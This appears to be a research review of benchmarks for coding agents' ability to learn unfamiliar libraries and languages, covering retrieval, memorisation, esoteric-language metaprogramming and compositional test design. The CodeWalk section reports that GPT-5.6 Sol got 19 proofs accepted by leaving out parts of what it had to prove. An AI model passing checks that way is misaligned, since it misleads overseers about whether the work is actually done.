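Agents often look for code by searching for words from the task, which works badly when the code uses different words. For example, a shop owner's request that customers always pay the lowest price doesn't contain the word "merge", though the relevant code may use it. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests the search step on its own. It counts a file as relevant if the agent needs to read it next, even if another file shares more words with the request.

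A matching word can also mislead an agent. In another ContextBench case, an agent was fixing a time-zone bug in the web framework Django that affected three kinds of database. It searched for a function name that appears only in the MySQL code and then fixed only that code, even though it had reproduced the bug in SQLite, one of the other two.

The hardest recent test, *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), offers few such clues. It gives agents 100 proposals for new features in projects that average 2.4 million lines of code. A typical proposal is about 5,000 words long but mentions only 7.3% of the classes that have to change by name. In FeatureBench, an earlier benchmark with detailed specifications, the figure is 38.7%.

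The best of 28 agents, using Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the tasks. Each agent opened between 32% and 83% of the existing functions that the real solution changed, but nearly all the agents edited only 21% to 53% of those functions. Some of that gap may be harmless, because a different solution can be correct without changing the same functions.

The researchers then gave three agents a list of the files involved and a specification of the API, both taken from the real solution. The share of tasks solved rose from 14% to 34% for Claude Opus 5, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 1% to 17% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The specification also settled design decisions, so the improvement can't all be due to finding the code more easily. Even with this help, the best agent failed about two-thirds of the tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

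### Handing over the right code

An evaluator can remove the search by giving the model the relevant code, as Sam-Bodden did in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix 70 bugs from SWE-bench Verified without running any code. It fixed 19 when it got the right files in full, about 25,000 tokens on average, and 25 when it got only the parts that needed editing, about 7,000 tokens. The shorter version also showed the model where to make its changes, which might explain the difference, but the difference could also be chance. When Sam-Bodden repeated the shorter condition with identical inputs, the model fixed 23 bugs, and the result changed for six bugs.

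Replacing code with a summary worked much worse. Sam-Bodden asked 45 questions about how Python classes behave. The model answered 27 correctly from the source code, 6 from signatures and built-in descriptions, and 4 from short summaries. Summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were no more useful than those by a tiny model. They were about a sixth as long as the code, so a longer summary might keep more of the rules. But shortening a library test's material this way may remove the rule being tested.

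### What models remember about well-known repositories

All these tests of finding and reading have a further problem when the codebase is famous, because a model may already know what is in it. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters, using ten well-known Python projects, including Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. Claude Opus 4.6 explored each project's code, wrote and checked an answer, and then wrote a question to match it. This produced 528 questions that can be answered from the code. Another 100 depend on the documentation.

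Four models answered every question under three conditions:

- **Closed-book:** the model gets only the question.
- **Code-only:** an agent can explore the project, but the researchers have deleted its manuals, comments and built-in descriptions.
- **Documented:** the agent can explore the complete project.

GPT-5.4 graded each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and specificity. The final score is the total divided by 15. These are the averages over the four models:

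| Questions | Closed-book | Code-only | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that depend on documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |
| 528 answerable from code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

On the documentation questions, closed-book scores ranged from 0.56 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6. Access to the code added 0.231 on average, and documentation added another 0.071. On the larger set, code added 0.357 and, as intended, documentation added almost nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with documentation on that set, possibly because it used its limited number of steps to read pages that didn't help.

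Claude could have earned part of its closed-book score of 0.68 without remembering the answers. Answers earn points for specificity when they name files and functions, even if the names are wrong. Without those points, Claude's score would be 0.62. The questions also contain hints. One about the mathematics library SymPy names four of its functions, and a name like "igcdex" suggests a greatest common divisor. To estimate how much a model can score by guessing, an evaluator could ask similar questions about an invented library.

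Even so, the models had clearly learned a lot about these projects in training, and the gain of 0.231 measures only what reading the code added. A model that had never seen Django would have to learn far more from the code to reach 0.860. An agent that has the code can also use what it remembers to choose which file to open. A high score on Django is therefore poor evidence that an agent could learn an unfamiliar library of the same size.

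*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) alters the familiar surface clues in a repository. With these changes, GPT-5.4-mini's score on questions about the code fell from 70.35 to 65.71, and it read 35% more text. More than 80% of the extra actions it took were for exploring the repository. Familiarity seems to have saved the model a lot of searching, and reading more made up for most of the loss. *SWE-QA-Pro* (Cai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses little-known projects instead and leaves out questions that a simple search can answer.

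### Varying length and novelty separately

The largest open-source codebases also tend to be well known, so ordinary benchmarks can't easily separate the effect of length from the effect of novelty. A better test needs a familiar library and a matched library, meaning an invented one with the same structure and difficulty. The evaluator gives the agent equivalent tasks for both libraries in three settings:

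- **Alone:** the agent gets only the library.
- **Irrelevant code:** the evaluator adds code for an unrelated job, such as editing photos, up to a total of 200,000 tokens.
- **Similar code:** the total is the same, but the added code comes from other shop software, with a merge function that keeps the higher price.

The irrelevant code should be a working project, because files in real code are connected. *LONGCODEU* (2025) criticises earlier tests for joining independent snippets. The project could be generated, as in *LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which produced codebases in ten languages for tests of up to a million tokens. The task must also state which library to use, or an agent could reasonably choose the wrong library's `merge`.

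With the same price lists as before, an agent that follows the similar library by mistake gets {tea 4, milk 5} instead of {tea 3, milk 2}.

These invented scores for the unfamiliar library show how to read the results:

| Alone | Irrelevant code | Similar code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 78% | The agent copes with this much code |
| 80% | 50% | 48% | Length is the main problem |
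| 80% | 78% | 45% | The agent confuses the two shop libraries |
| 35% | 34% | 33% | The agent struggles with the library itself |

The familiar library shows whether novelty makes length more harmful. Suppose irrelevant code lowers the score from 90% to 85% for the familiar library and from 80% to 55% for the unfamiliar one. The extra loss is

$$(80-55)-(90-85)=20 \text{ points}.$$

This would suggest that the agent uses memory to fill in what it fails to find. If both scores had fallen by 25 points, length would have hurt performance equally on both libraries. With 200 independent tasks in each condition, the extra loss has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so an extra loss of 20 points is probably real, while one of 8 could easily be chance. Scores close to 0% or 100% can also hide a difference, because they leave little room to fall or rise.

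One more run helps separate the three abilities. The evaluator keeps the irrelevant code but tells the agent which files and lines matter. Suppose the agent scores 50% without this help, 65% with it, and 80% when it gets the library alone. It then loses roughly 15 points to finding the code, 15 to distraction by the irrelevant code, and 20 to failures to understand the library or write the program. A log of the lines the agent opened can check the first figure. If the agent had already opened the right lines in most of its failed runs, the help showed it which lines were important rather than where to find them.

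An agent with a search tool may never read the added code. A search for "merge" finds the right file immediately among photo-editing code, but returns two candidates when the other shop software is present. The evaluator should therefore report both the size of the codebase and how many tokens the agent read. To test the effect of a long input directly, the evaluator has to put all the code in the prompt.

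## Learning by running code

An agent can also learn about a library by running small programs with it and looking at the results. Suppose the manual for the price-list library says that `merge` keeps the lower price but doesn't mention free items, which the shop stores with a price of 0. The agent might guess that 0 counts as the lowest price, or that the library treats 0 as a missing price and ignores it. To find out, it can merge {tea 4} with {tea 0}. A result of {tea 0} supports the first guess, and {tea 4} supports the second.

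The agent has to choose a trial run for which its guesses predict different results. Merging {tea 4} with {tea 3} gives {tea 3} under both guesses, so the agent would learn nothing about free items from it. After the run, the agent has to accept the result, even if it was confident in the other guess, and use the corrected rule in its program.

A test that lets the agent answer only once measures only its first guess. An agent that would have fixed its mistake after running the code once scores zero, just like an agent that would never have found the mistake.

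### Five attempts in an awkward language

Two studies of the same problems, published three months apart, show how much this can matter. The first, from March 2026, is by Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*. They wrote 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or checking that brackets match, and asked models to solve them in five rare and deliberately awkward languages:

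- **Brainfuck** has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents.
- **Befunge-98** programs are grids of characters, and the computer can read them in any of four directions.
- **Whitespace** ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Unlambda** builds every program by combining a few basic functions.
- **Shakespeare** programs look like plays, with characters whose dialogue does the calculations.

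The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript but almost none in the rare languages, even though they had the documentation. In the most successful setup, a model got up to five attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, it saw any error messages and how its output differed from the correct one. The best score in each language ranged from 0% on Whitespace to 11.2% on Befunge-98. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 achieved the 11.2% at its "xhigh" reasoning setting.

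This feedback seems to have helped only slightly more than extra guesses would have. GPT-5.4 solved nine Befunge-98 problems with feedback. In a separate run with eight independent tries and no feedback, it solved seven at least once. On Brainfuck, it solved five with feedback and three without. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and using a second model to criticise the failed programs didn't help.

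GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually ran but often gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before running. For example, its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the main obstacle was the models' unfamiliarity with the languages, not the way they retried.

### The same problems with a workspace

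In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents the same problems in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. Each agent worked through all 80 in a fixed order in one long session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs any number of times on inputs it made up. It could also submit three solutions per problem for grading by six hidden tests, but it never saw the tests' inputs or correct outputs. The researchers left out Unlambda because the interpreter that runs Unlambda code was too slow.

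The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |

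When the researchers repeated the sessions, none of these counts varied by more than two problems. The same six models are hard to tell apart on SWE-bench Verified, where they all score between 73.0% and 79.6%.

Two models appear in both studies. GPT-5.4 xhigh had solved 16 of the 320 problems in these four languages (5%) with five attempts per problem, and it solved 319 as an agent. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from 1 to 36. The Kimi comparison is less certain because the second study's appendix lists the model as "kimi-k2-thinking", which may be a different version.

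GPT-5.4's earlier score was therefore a poor guide to what it could do with an unfamiliar language. But the two studies differ in several ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to unlimited runs. The agents could also keep notes and code between problems, invent their own tests and use other programming languages. On Whitespace, some of the improvement probably came because the agents no longer had to type the program. Sharma and colleagues note that ordinary text editing tends to silently corrupt Whitespace code, so an agent has to produce it with a script.

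A more direct test of the effect of running code limited how many times an agent could use the interpreter on each problem, from three runs to unlimited runs. More runs helped Opus on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but helped Sonnet only on Befunge-98. Haiku stayed near zero however many runs it had. Even when allowed 30 runs, Opus often needed three or fewer for the Brainfuck problems it solved. The limits don't completely restrict experiments, because an agent can write its own simulator of the language, as Opus did for Befunge-98.

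### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly switched from writing code by hand to writing Python programs that generated it. This technique is called metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

A small piece of Brainfuck shows why this helps. The code `>[-<+>]<` adds the number in one memory cell to the cell on its left. The first arrow moves to the right-hand cell. The commands in brackets repeat until that cell reaches zero, each time taking one away from it and adding one to the left-hand cell. The last arrow moves back. Brainfuck has no names for cells, so a programmer has to count arrows, and one miscount breaks the program. A Python function called `add` can produce this code with the right number of arrows for any two cells, so the agent can refer to cells by name instead of counting.

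Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two whole numbers, which is hard in Brainfuck because numbers arrive as typed characters and a memory cell can't hold more than 255. Opus's 1,884-byte handwritten program failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python library of helper functions and used it to generate a 24,500-byte program, which passed. It used the same helpers for the rest of the session.

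In another recorded session, with slightly looser rules, Opus's first generator for this problem passed only two of the six tests. Opus worked out that the program couldn't handle large or negative numbers. It then rewrote the generator to store each number as a sign and a row of decimal digits, rather than patching the Brainfuck code.

Sharma and colleagues then banned generators. On Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 xhigh. Changing the generators' language from Python mattered much less. Opus solved 63 problems with generators in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79. The ban also removed the agents' shell, so they could no longer use it for other tasks, such as running scripts that try many inputs at once. The drop may therefore overstate how much the generators contributed.

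### Giving weaker agents advice or working code

Weaker agents may fail because they never think of using a generator, or because they can't build one that works. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them two kinds of help. In some runs, the agent received written advice, based on Opus's session, to write a generator, build reusable functions, store numbers as decimal digits and test locally. In other runs, it also received a small library of working Python code, but no solved problems.

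| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |

Advice alone helped little. With the library, Sonnet matched Opus's own score on Brainfuck and beat it on Befunge-98. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the strategy but struggled to write the code for it. Haiku solved almost nothing even with the same files.

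The helper library was itself unfamiliar, so this was also an accidental test of library learning. The test was fairly easy because the library was in Python and had functions with plain names such as "clear" and "copy". The library also did some of the hardest work, including arithmetic on large numbers.

The Befunge-98 result is stranger because the library contained only a small simulator written in Python, and the agents could already run the official interpreter as often as they liked. Yet GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 11 problems to solving 64. The simulator may have worked as a better manual, since its code contains the exact rules of Befunge-98 in Python, which the model knows well.

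### Learning a language or translating it

Arguably, the agents avoided learning Brainfuck. Once the helper functions worked, an agent could plan its solutions in Python, where it already knew how to sort a list or find a common divisor. When Opus had to write Brainfuck directly, it failed more than half of the problems it had solved with the helpers. If so, the high scores mostly measure skill in Python. Similarly, a model can pass a swap test by translating the altered program back into ordinary C.

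The opposing argument is that an agent has to know a language's rules to write a translator for it, just as it would to write an interpreter in a swap test. To write `add`, it has to know when a Brainfuck loop stops and what happens when a cell goes past 255. If it has a rule wrong, every program that uses the helper will be wrong. Human programmers also write translators. A compiler translates a convenient language into processor instructions, and its author has to know those instructions very well. The agents could also write some Brainfuck without a generator. GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems that way, compared with 5 in the March study.

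The second argument is convincing for Brainfuck, because the language has only eight commands and a general translator needs nearly all of them. It is weaker for a library with hundreds of functions. An agent could write helpers around the three functions it understands and do everything else in ordinary Python, so its helpers would show only that it had learned those three functions.

An evaluator can check which library features the helpers use and then set a task that needs a different one. The evaluator can also show the agent a short program that uses the library and ask what it will print, without letting the agent run it. An agent that knows the rules should predict most outputs correctly, however it prefers to write its own code.

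### Choosing experiments in invented languages

*CFLBench*, by Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues, introduces 19 small programming languages, invented to avoid ones that models may already know. They all use a similar set of short commands but differ in control flow, the rules that decide which command runs next. For example, a "jump" in one language might take effect only after the next command has run.

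Each language has four tasks. The two "passive" tasks mainly require a model to generalise from a few example programs. The two "active" tasks are designed to reward models that write test programs, run them and revise their ideas about the language.

| Model | Passive tasks | Active tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 94.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.7% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.2% | 31.6% |

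With 19 languages, each column covers 38 tasks. For all three models, the gap between passive and active tasks is too large to be chance. GPT 5.2 leads Claude by only seven active tasks, which could be luck.

Rustagi and colleagues conclude that learning a language's rules through interaction is a separate difficulty from learning them from examples. That is plausible, but the active tasks may simply be harder. A fairer comparison would use the same tasks for two groups of runs. In the first group, the models would choose their own test programs, and in the second, they would receive the programs and results from the first. If the second group does just as well, choosing the test programs wasn't the difficult part. If both do badly, the models probably struggle to draw the right conclusions from the results.

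*jqBench* (Verbruggen et al., 2026) tested models on jq, a widely used language for searching and editing structured data. Automatic feedback was crucial, but access to the documentation didn't help. Models have probably seen a lot of jq in training, so they may have needed the documentation less than they would for a new library.

### Learning curves over a session

A learning curve plots an agent's performance against its experience. Experience can be measured in tasks completed, trial runs or tokens used, and performance can be measured as the share of tasks solved or the number of failed runs before each success. An agent that learns faster has a steeper curve, so the slope indicates skill-acquisition efficiency.

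Sharma and colleagues plotted the number of problems solved against the tokens used for the first 20 problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which are all easy. The result is something close to a learning curve. Opus solved all 20 in both languages with fewer tokens than Sonnet, and needed about half as many on Befunge-98. The researchers attribute this to Opus finding a reusable strategy earlier, so that it needed fewer tokens for later problems.

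But a rising curve doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. An agent could also learn a lot and still have a flat curve if the tasks get harder, as the 80 problems do during the session.

To separate the two, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run every system twice on the same tasks. (Their benchmark is unrelated to Tencent's CL-bench.) In one run the system keeps its experience from earlier tasks, and in the other it starts each task fresh. If $r_t$ is the score on task $t$, the gain from experience is

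$$g_t = r_t^{\text{kept}} - r_t^{\text{fresh}}.$$

An easy task raises both scores, so its easiness mostly cancels out. In this invented example, an agent does four tasks with the price-list library, each scored out of 100:

| Task | Keeps its experience | Starts fresh | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 85 | 70 | 15 |

The agent's score rises by 45 points over the session. The score in fresh runs rises by 30 points, so two-thirds of the improvement comes from easier tasks.

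Agents that start with high scores have less room to improve. Asawa and colleagues therefore also divide the average gain by the largest gain the system could have had:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{kept}} - \bar{r}^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{fresh}}}.$$

Here the averages are 62.5 and 55, so the agent achieved 7.5 of a possible 45 points, or 17%. The researchers also average over five runs, which can use different task orders, so that one lucky order doesn't determine the result.

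*Continual Learning Bench* has six kinds of task. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with unhelpful table and column names. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent can send up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it needs fewer. In another, according to Snorkel AI's page on the benchmark, an agent resolves 19 issues in a shared codebase and scores higher for taking fewer steps.

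The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history kept in the input, achieved 25.4% of its possible gain. The same model achieved 18.2% with a notepad that it had to keep up to date, so a special memory system doesn't necessarily help.

Halfway through the database task, the researchers rename tables and change the format of some columns to test whether an agent can drop a belief that used to be true. Asawa and colleagues report that systems often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. An evaluator could run a similar test with the price-list library by changing `merge` halfway through a session so that it keeps the higher price, then counting the agent's wrong answers before it notices the change.

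Opus clearly reused its helper functions in the EsoLang-Bench sessions, but there were no fresh runs for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the later problems it would have solved with an empty workspace.

### Carrying experience from one task to another

Experience can also carry over between separate sessions if the agent gets a record of earlier work. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE Context Bench* with bug reports from open-source projects. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work on 1,100 "experience" tasks and saved a record of each attempt. They then collected 376 related tasks, using the links developers made between bug reports and fixes.

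On a subset of 99 related tasks, Claude solved 26 without any records of earlier tasks. It solved 34 when the researchers gave it a short summary of the right earlier task, and 27 when they gave it the full record instead. The summaries averaged 217 tokens and the full records about 25,600. When Claude had to choose from all the summaries itself, it found the right one for 36% of the tasks and solved 22.

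With only 99 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. On all 376 tasks, the right summary raised Claude's count from 74 to 88 and cut its average number of actions from 45 to 36. GPT-5.3 Codex improved less, from 22.6% to 23.9%.

Some of this improvement may not come from learning about the project. For at least 113 of the 376 related tasks, the developers had fixed the earlier bug and the related one with the same code change, so a summary of the earlier attempt could contain the answer. The summaries could also be misleading, because the researchers deliberately kept records of failed attempts.

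Correct examples can help a lot when the new problems resemble them. Wang, Amjith and colleagues (*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, 2025) had models write programs in rare languages, checked the programs by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy. Both languages are closely related to Python, which may explain why examples helped there but did so little in EsoLang-Bench.

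A test of whether an agent learns a library should use earlier and later tasks that share the library's rules but have different solutions. For example, an agent might first merge two price lists and later work out which shop is cheapest for a given basket. The evaluator also needs runs in which the agent practises on a different library first, like the comparison in the PriCoder study. If practice with a calendar library helps just as much, the gain isn't evidence that the agent learned how `merge` works.

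## Applying what was learned in new combinations

An agent can call every function in a library correctly without having learned the library's abstractions. Suppose the manual for the price-list library has one example of `merge` and one of `discount`. An agent that copies both calls will pass a test of each function. But a program that needs both functions also depends on how they affect each other, which neither example shows.

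To find out whether the agent learned the rules, the evaluator has to set problems that the rules settle but the examples don't.

### Four test items

For these items, the manual has five rules and one example of each operation on its own:

- `merge` keeps the lower price of each item. An item with a price on only one list keeps that price.
- A sold-out item has no price.
- `discount` takes 2 off every price of 5 or more.
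- Discounts come last, so a program must not merge lists that it has already discounted.
- `revise` replaces the prices on an old list with those on a new one.

The first item is a case that the manual omits. The agent has to predict, without running any code, what `merge` does with {tea sold out, milk 2} and {tea 4, milk sold out}. No example contains a sold-out item, so the agent can't copy the answer. Under the rules, the result is {tea 4, milk 2}, but an agent that assumes `merge` works like Python's `update` will answer {tea 4, milk sold out}.

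The second item combines two operations that the manual never shows together. The task is to "apply the discount and combine the two shops' lists", which are {tea 5, milk 6} and {tea 4, milk 7}. Merging first gives {tea 4, milk 6}, and the discount then gives {tea 4, milk 4}. An agent that copies the manual's two examples in the order the task mentions them discounts first and gets {tea 3, milk 4}.

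In the third item, the agent has to notice that a program breaks a rule. The program discounts {milk 6} and {milk 7} and then merges them. It runs without an error and prints {milk 4}, but the correct order, merging first, gives the same result, so checking the output won't reveal the mistake. The agent also has to name two prices for which the program would give the wrong result. The only whole-number prices that work are 5 and 4, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

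The last item doesn't name the operation. A café buys each ingredient from whichever of two suppliers charges less, and the agent has to work out the price the café pays for each. With the usual lists, {tea 4, milk 2} and {tea 3, milk 5}, the answer is {tea 3, milk 2}. This item is paired with the earlier task in which the second list corrects the first, where the answer is {tea 3, milk 5}. An agent can't solve both just by searching the manual for words from the task or by calling `merge` every time.

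The third item needs correct programs mixed in with the faulty ones, or an agent could pass by rejecting everything. PotARCin, the benchmark that had models use each puzzle rule in five ways, illustrates this risk. To pass one of its tests, a model must judge five examples correctly. On 50 new puzzles, always answering "invalid" would have passed 16% of the time, and MiniMax M2.5 passed 14%. Beger and colleagues also found that models were worst at spotting mistakes made by people. On the new puzzles, the models accepted 47% to 71% of these, but at most 23% of the mistakes produced by damaging a correct program. The faulty programs in a library test should therefore include real mistakes by programmers.

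### Correct syntax without a working program

*Syntax Without Semantics* (Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowing a language's parts can be very different from writing whole programs in it. Its experiment uses PyLang, an invented language that looks like JavaScript but has very few features. PyLang has no "for" loops and no standard library, so a program must include its own code for tasks such as sorting a list or turning text into a number.

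The researchers trained one copy of each of three Qwen3 models on Python solutions to 2,250 problems and another copy on PyLang solutions to the same problems, then tested them on 352 others. Before training, 77% of the largest model's PyLang programs contained syntax errors, and it solved 7.4% of the problems. After training, it had learned to write valid PyLang, with syntax errors in only 2.5% of its programs, but it still solved only 47.2% of the problems. The copy trained on Python solved 63.6%.

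Part of this gap arises because PyLang programs have to do more by hand, which leaves more room for mistakes. The gap for the largest model was 13 percentage points on 238 problems that hardly needed Python's standard library, and 35.5 on the 31 problems that relied on it most. The Python copy had also seen vast amounts of Python before the experiment, so the comparison doesn't show that PyLang is unusually hard to learn from 2,250 examples.

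With the complete code of the PyLang interpreter in its prompt and no extra training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16.5% of the problems. Adding only snippets of working PyLang raised this to 40.3%, and adding only a rule against a common mistake with grids raised it to 37.4%. With both, it solved 58.0%, compared with 87.5% in Python. The researchers conclude that showing a model how to work within the language's limits helps far more than stating the limits. Sonnet 4.5's scores barely support this, since the snippets and the rule helped almost equally. The older Sonnet 4's scores fit the claim better, because rules without snippets lowered its score from 12.5% to 8.2%.

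When Sonnet 4.5 solved a problem in Python but not in PyLang, it usually had the right plan. Another model compared the two programs and attributed 75% of these 112 failures to coding errors and 16% to the use of a different algorithm. So a model can have the right plan and every rule of the language available to it, and still fail to write a working program. These models could not run their code, though, and the agents in the EsoLang-Bench sessions did much better in stranger languages once they could run theirs.

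### How accuracy falls as operations combine

As with long programs, ordinary unreliability alone would lower the score on a chain of $N$ operations to about $p^N$, where $p$ is the success rate on a single operation. Only a larger drop might show that combining operations is a separate difficulty.

*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this by joining existing programming problems into larger ones. In one set of tasks, an agent had to fix several bugs in related files. In another, it had to prove that a chain of functions was correct, with each function's output passed to the next. The numbers in brackets are what $p^N$ predicts from the score on single problems.

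| Task | Model | One problem | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 86.5% (100%) | 78.6% (100%) |
| Bugs | Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% (67%) | 43.5% (55%) |
| Proofs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% (88%) | 35.0% (83%) |
| Proofs | Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% (77%) | 57.9% (68%) |

Both models did worse than predicted every time. Neither completed a proof when the chain had ten functions. In 19 of these tasks, the proof checker accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's submission only because the model had left out parts of what it was supposed to prove.

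Combining problems adds requirements that none of them has alone. In a third set of tasks, the model had to work out how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. A function that is fast on a list of $n$ items may be slow if the previous function passes it $n^2$ items, and its own code doesn't show this. The discount rule has a similar effect in the price-list library.

But larger tasks were also harder in other ways. The agents fixing bugs saw only a list of failing tests and weren't told what the bugs were or how many there were, so they also had more searching to do. GPT-5.6 Sol used all ten rounds of corrections in every failed proof of two or three functions, and some of these might have succeeded with more rounds. To isolate the effect of combining operations, an evaluator could put the same operations in one task but apply them to unrelated lists, so that no result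 affects another. If the agent does well there but badly when the operations interact, the length of the task doesn't explain the failures.

Training Qwen3.5-9B on single bugs also helped it with pairs of bugs, but barely with groups of three. Its success rate rose from 44.6% to 63.4% on single bugs, from 18.3% to 42.7% on pairs, and from 7.4% to 8.7% on groups of three.

Longer chains can also lead a model to report problems that don't exist. Fang and colleagues asked models whether two Java programs always gave the same results. With ten steps in each program, the two frontier models still spotted nearly every difference, but they recognised only 46% and 51% of the equivalent pairs. A test of rule-breaking therefore needs long correct programs as well as short ones.

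The difficulty also depends on the code involved. In *Playing Psychic* (2026), chaining short Python functions lowered reasoning models' accuracy only slightly, while translating combined Java functions into Fortran, a language with less training data, lowered it sharply. Accuracy may therefore drop more with an unfamiliar library than it does in tests on familiar code.

### Right answers from unintended rules

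A model can also pass a test of combinations by using an unintended rule that happens to fit. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) groups simple grid puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside", so that a solver has to use the same concept in many situations. When Beger and colleagues had models state their rules for such puzzles, 27% of o3's correct answers rested on unintended or wrong rules. The share was similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.

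In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid, though it could easily have given the right answer on a different one.

More inputs per rule make such luck less likely. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved all ten test inputs on 23% of the puzzles and some but not all of them on another 70%. In many of these partly solved puzzles, its rule was probably only partly right, though it may also have had the right rule and applied it carelessly. On 69% of the puzzles, at least one model solved all ten inputs, so most were solvable.

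Three demonstrations may be too few to identify a rule. When the researchers trained a tiny model from scratch on the three demonstrations for each puzzle, it solved all ten inputs for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations, it did so for 58%. A model that fails a library test after seeing one example may likewise need more examples rather than a better grasp of abstractions.

The researchers also examined the models' internal representations. Qwen3.5-27B represented puzzles similarly when they required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, even if the puzzles looked different. Its representations matched the intended concepts less closely. The similarity between puzzles suggests that the model represents each operation somewhat generally, but the researchers haven't shown that it uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

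Testing a rule in several formats also exposes more failures than repeating tests in one format. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed in all five PotARCin formats. Five tests in different formats exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for five tests in the same format, a modest gain that required no extra tests. Requiring a model to pass every format can also change rankings. Kimi K2.5 scored below MiniMax M2.5 on the standard puzzles (63% against 73%) but passed all five formats almost twice as often (39% against 21%). On the new puzzles, no model passed all five more than 8% of the time.

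### Systems that build their own libraries

Some AI systems write reusable functions and store them for later problems. Researchers call this library learning, although the system writes the library instead of studying someone else's. If a system keeps using a stored function in new situations, that is good evidence that it has found a useful abstraction.

LEGO-Prover writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and stores small proven results called lemmas. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) reports that a growing library of lemmas let the system prove more theorems. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined the system's published logs in *Library Learning Doesn't* and found that, of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had learned, exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

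They found much the same in TroVE, which writes Python functions to solve maths problems. Across 3,201 test questions, it reused functions from its library in three correct solutions. Two of these used a function that checks whether a number is prime. When the researchers stopped TroVE from using its library, accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested.

LEGO-Prover may have adapted its lemmas instead of copying them. To test this, a follow-up study, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), measured how much of each lemma survived in the finished proofs. Lemmas helped with individual proofs, sometimes in edited form. But the lemmas LEGO-Prover had looked up were no more likely to appear in two different proofs than those it had never looked up.

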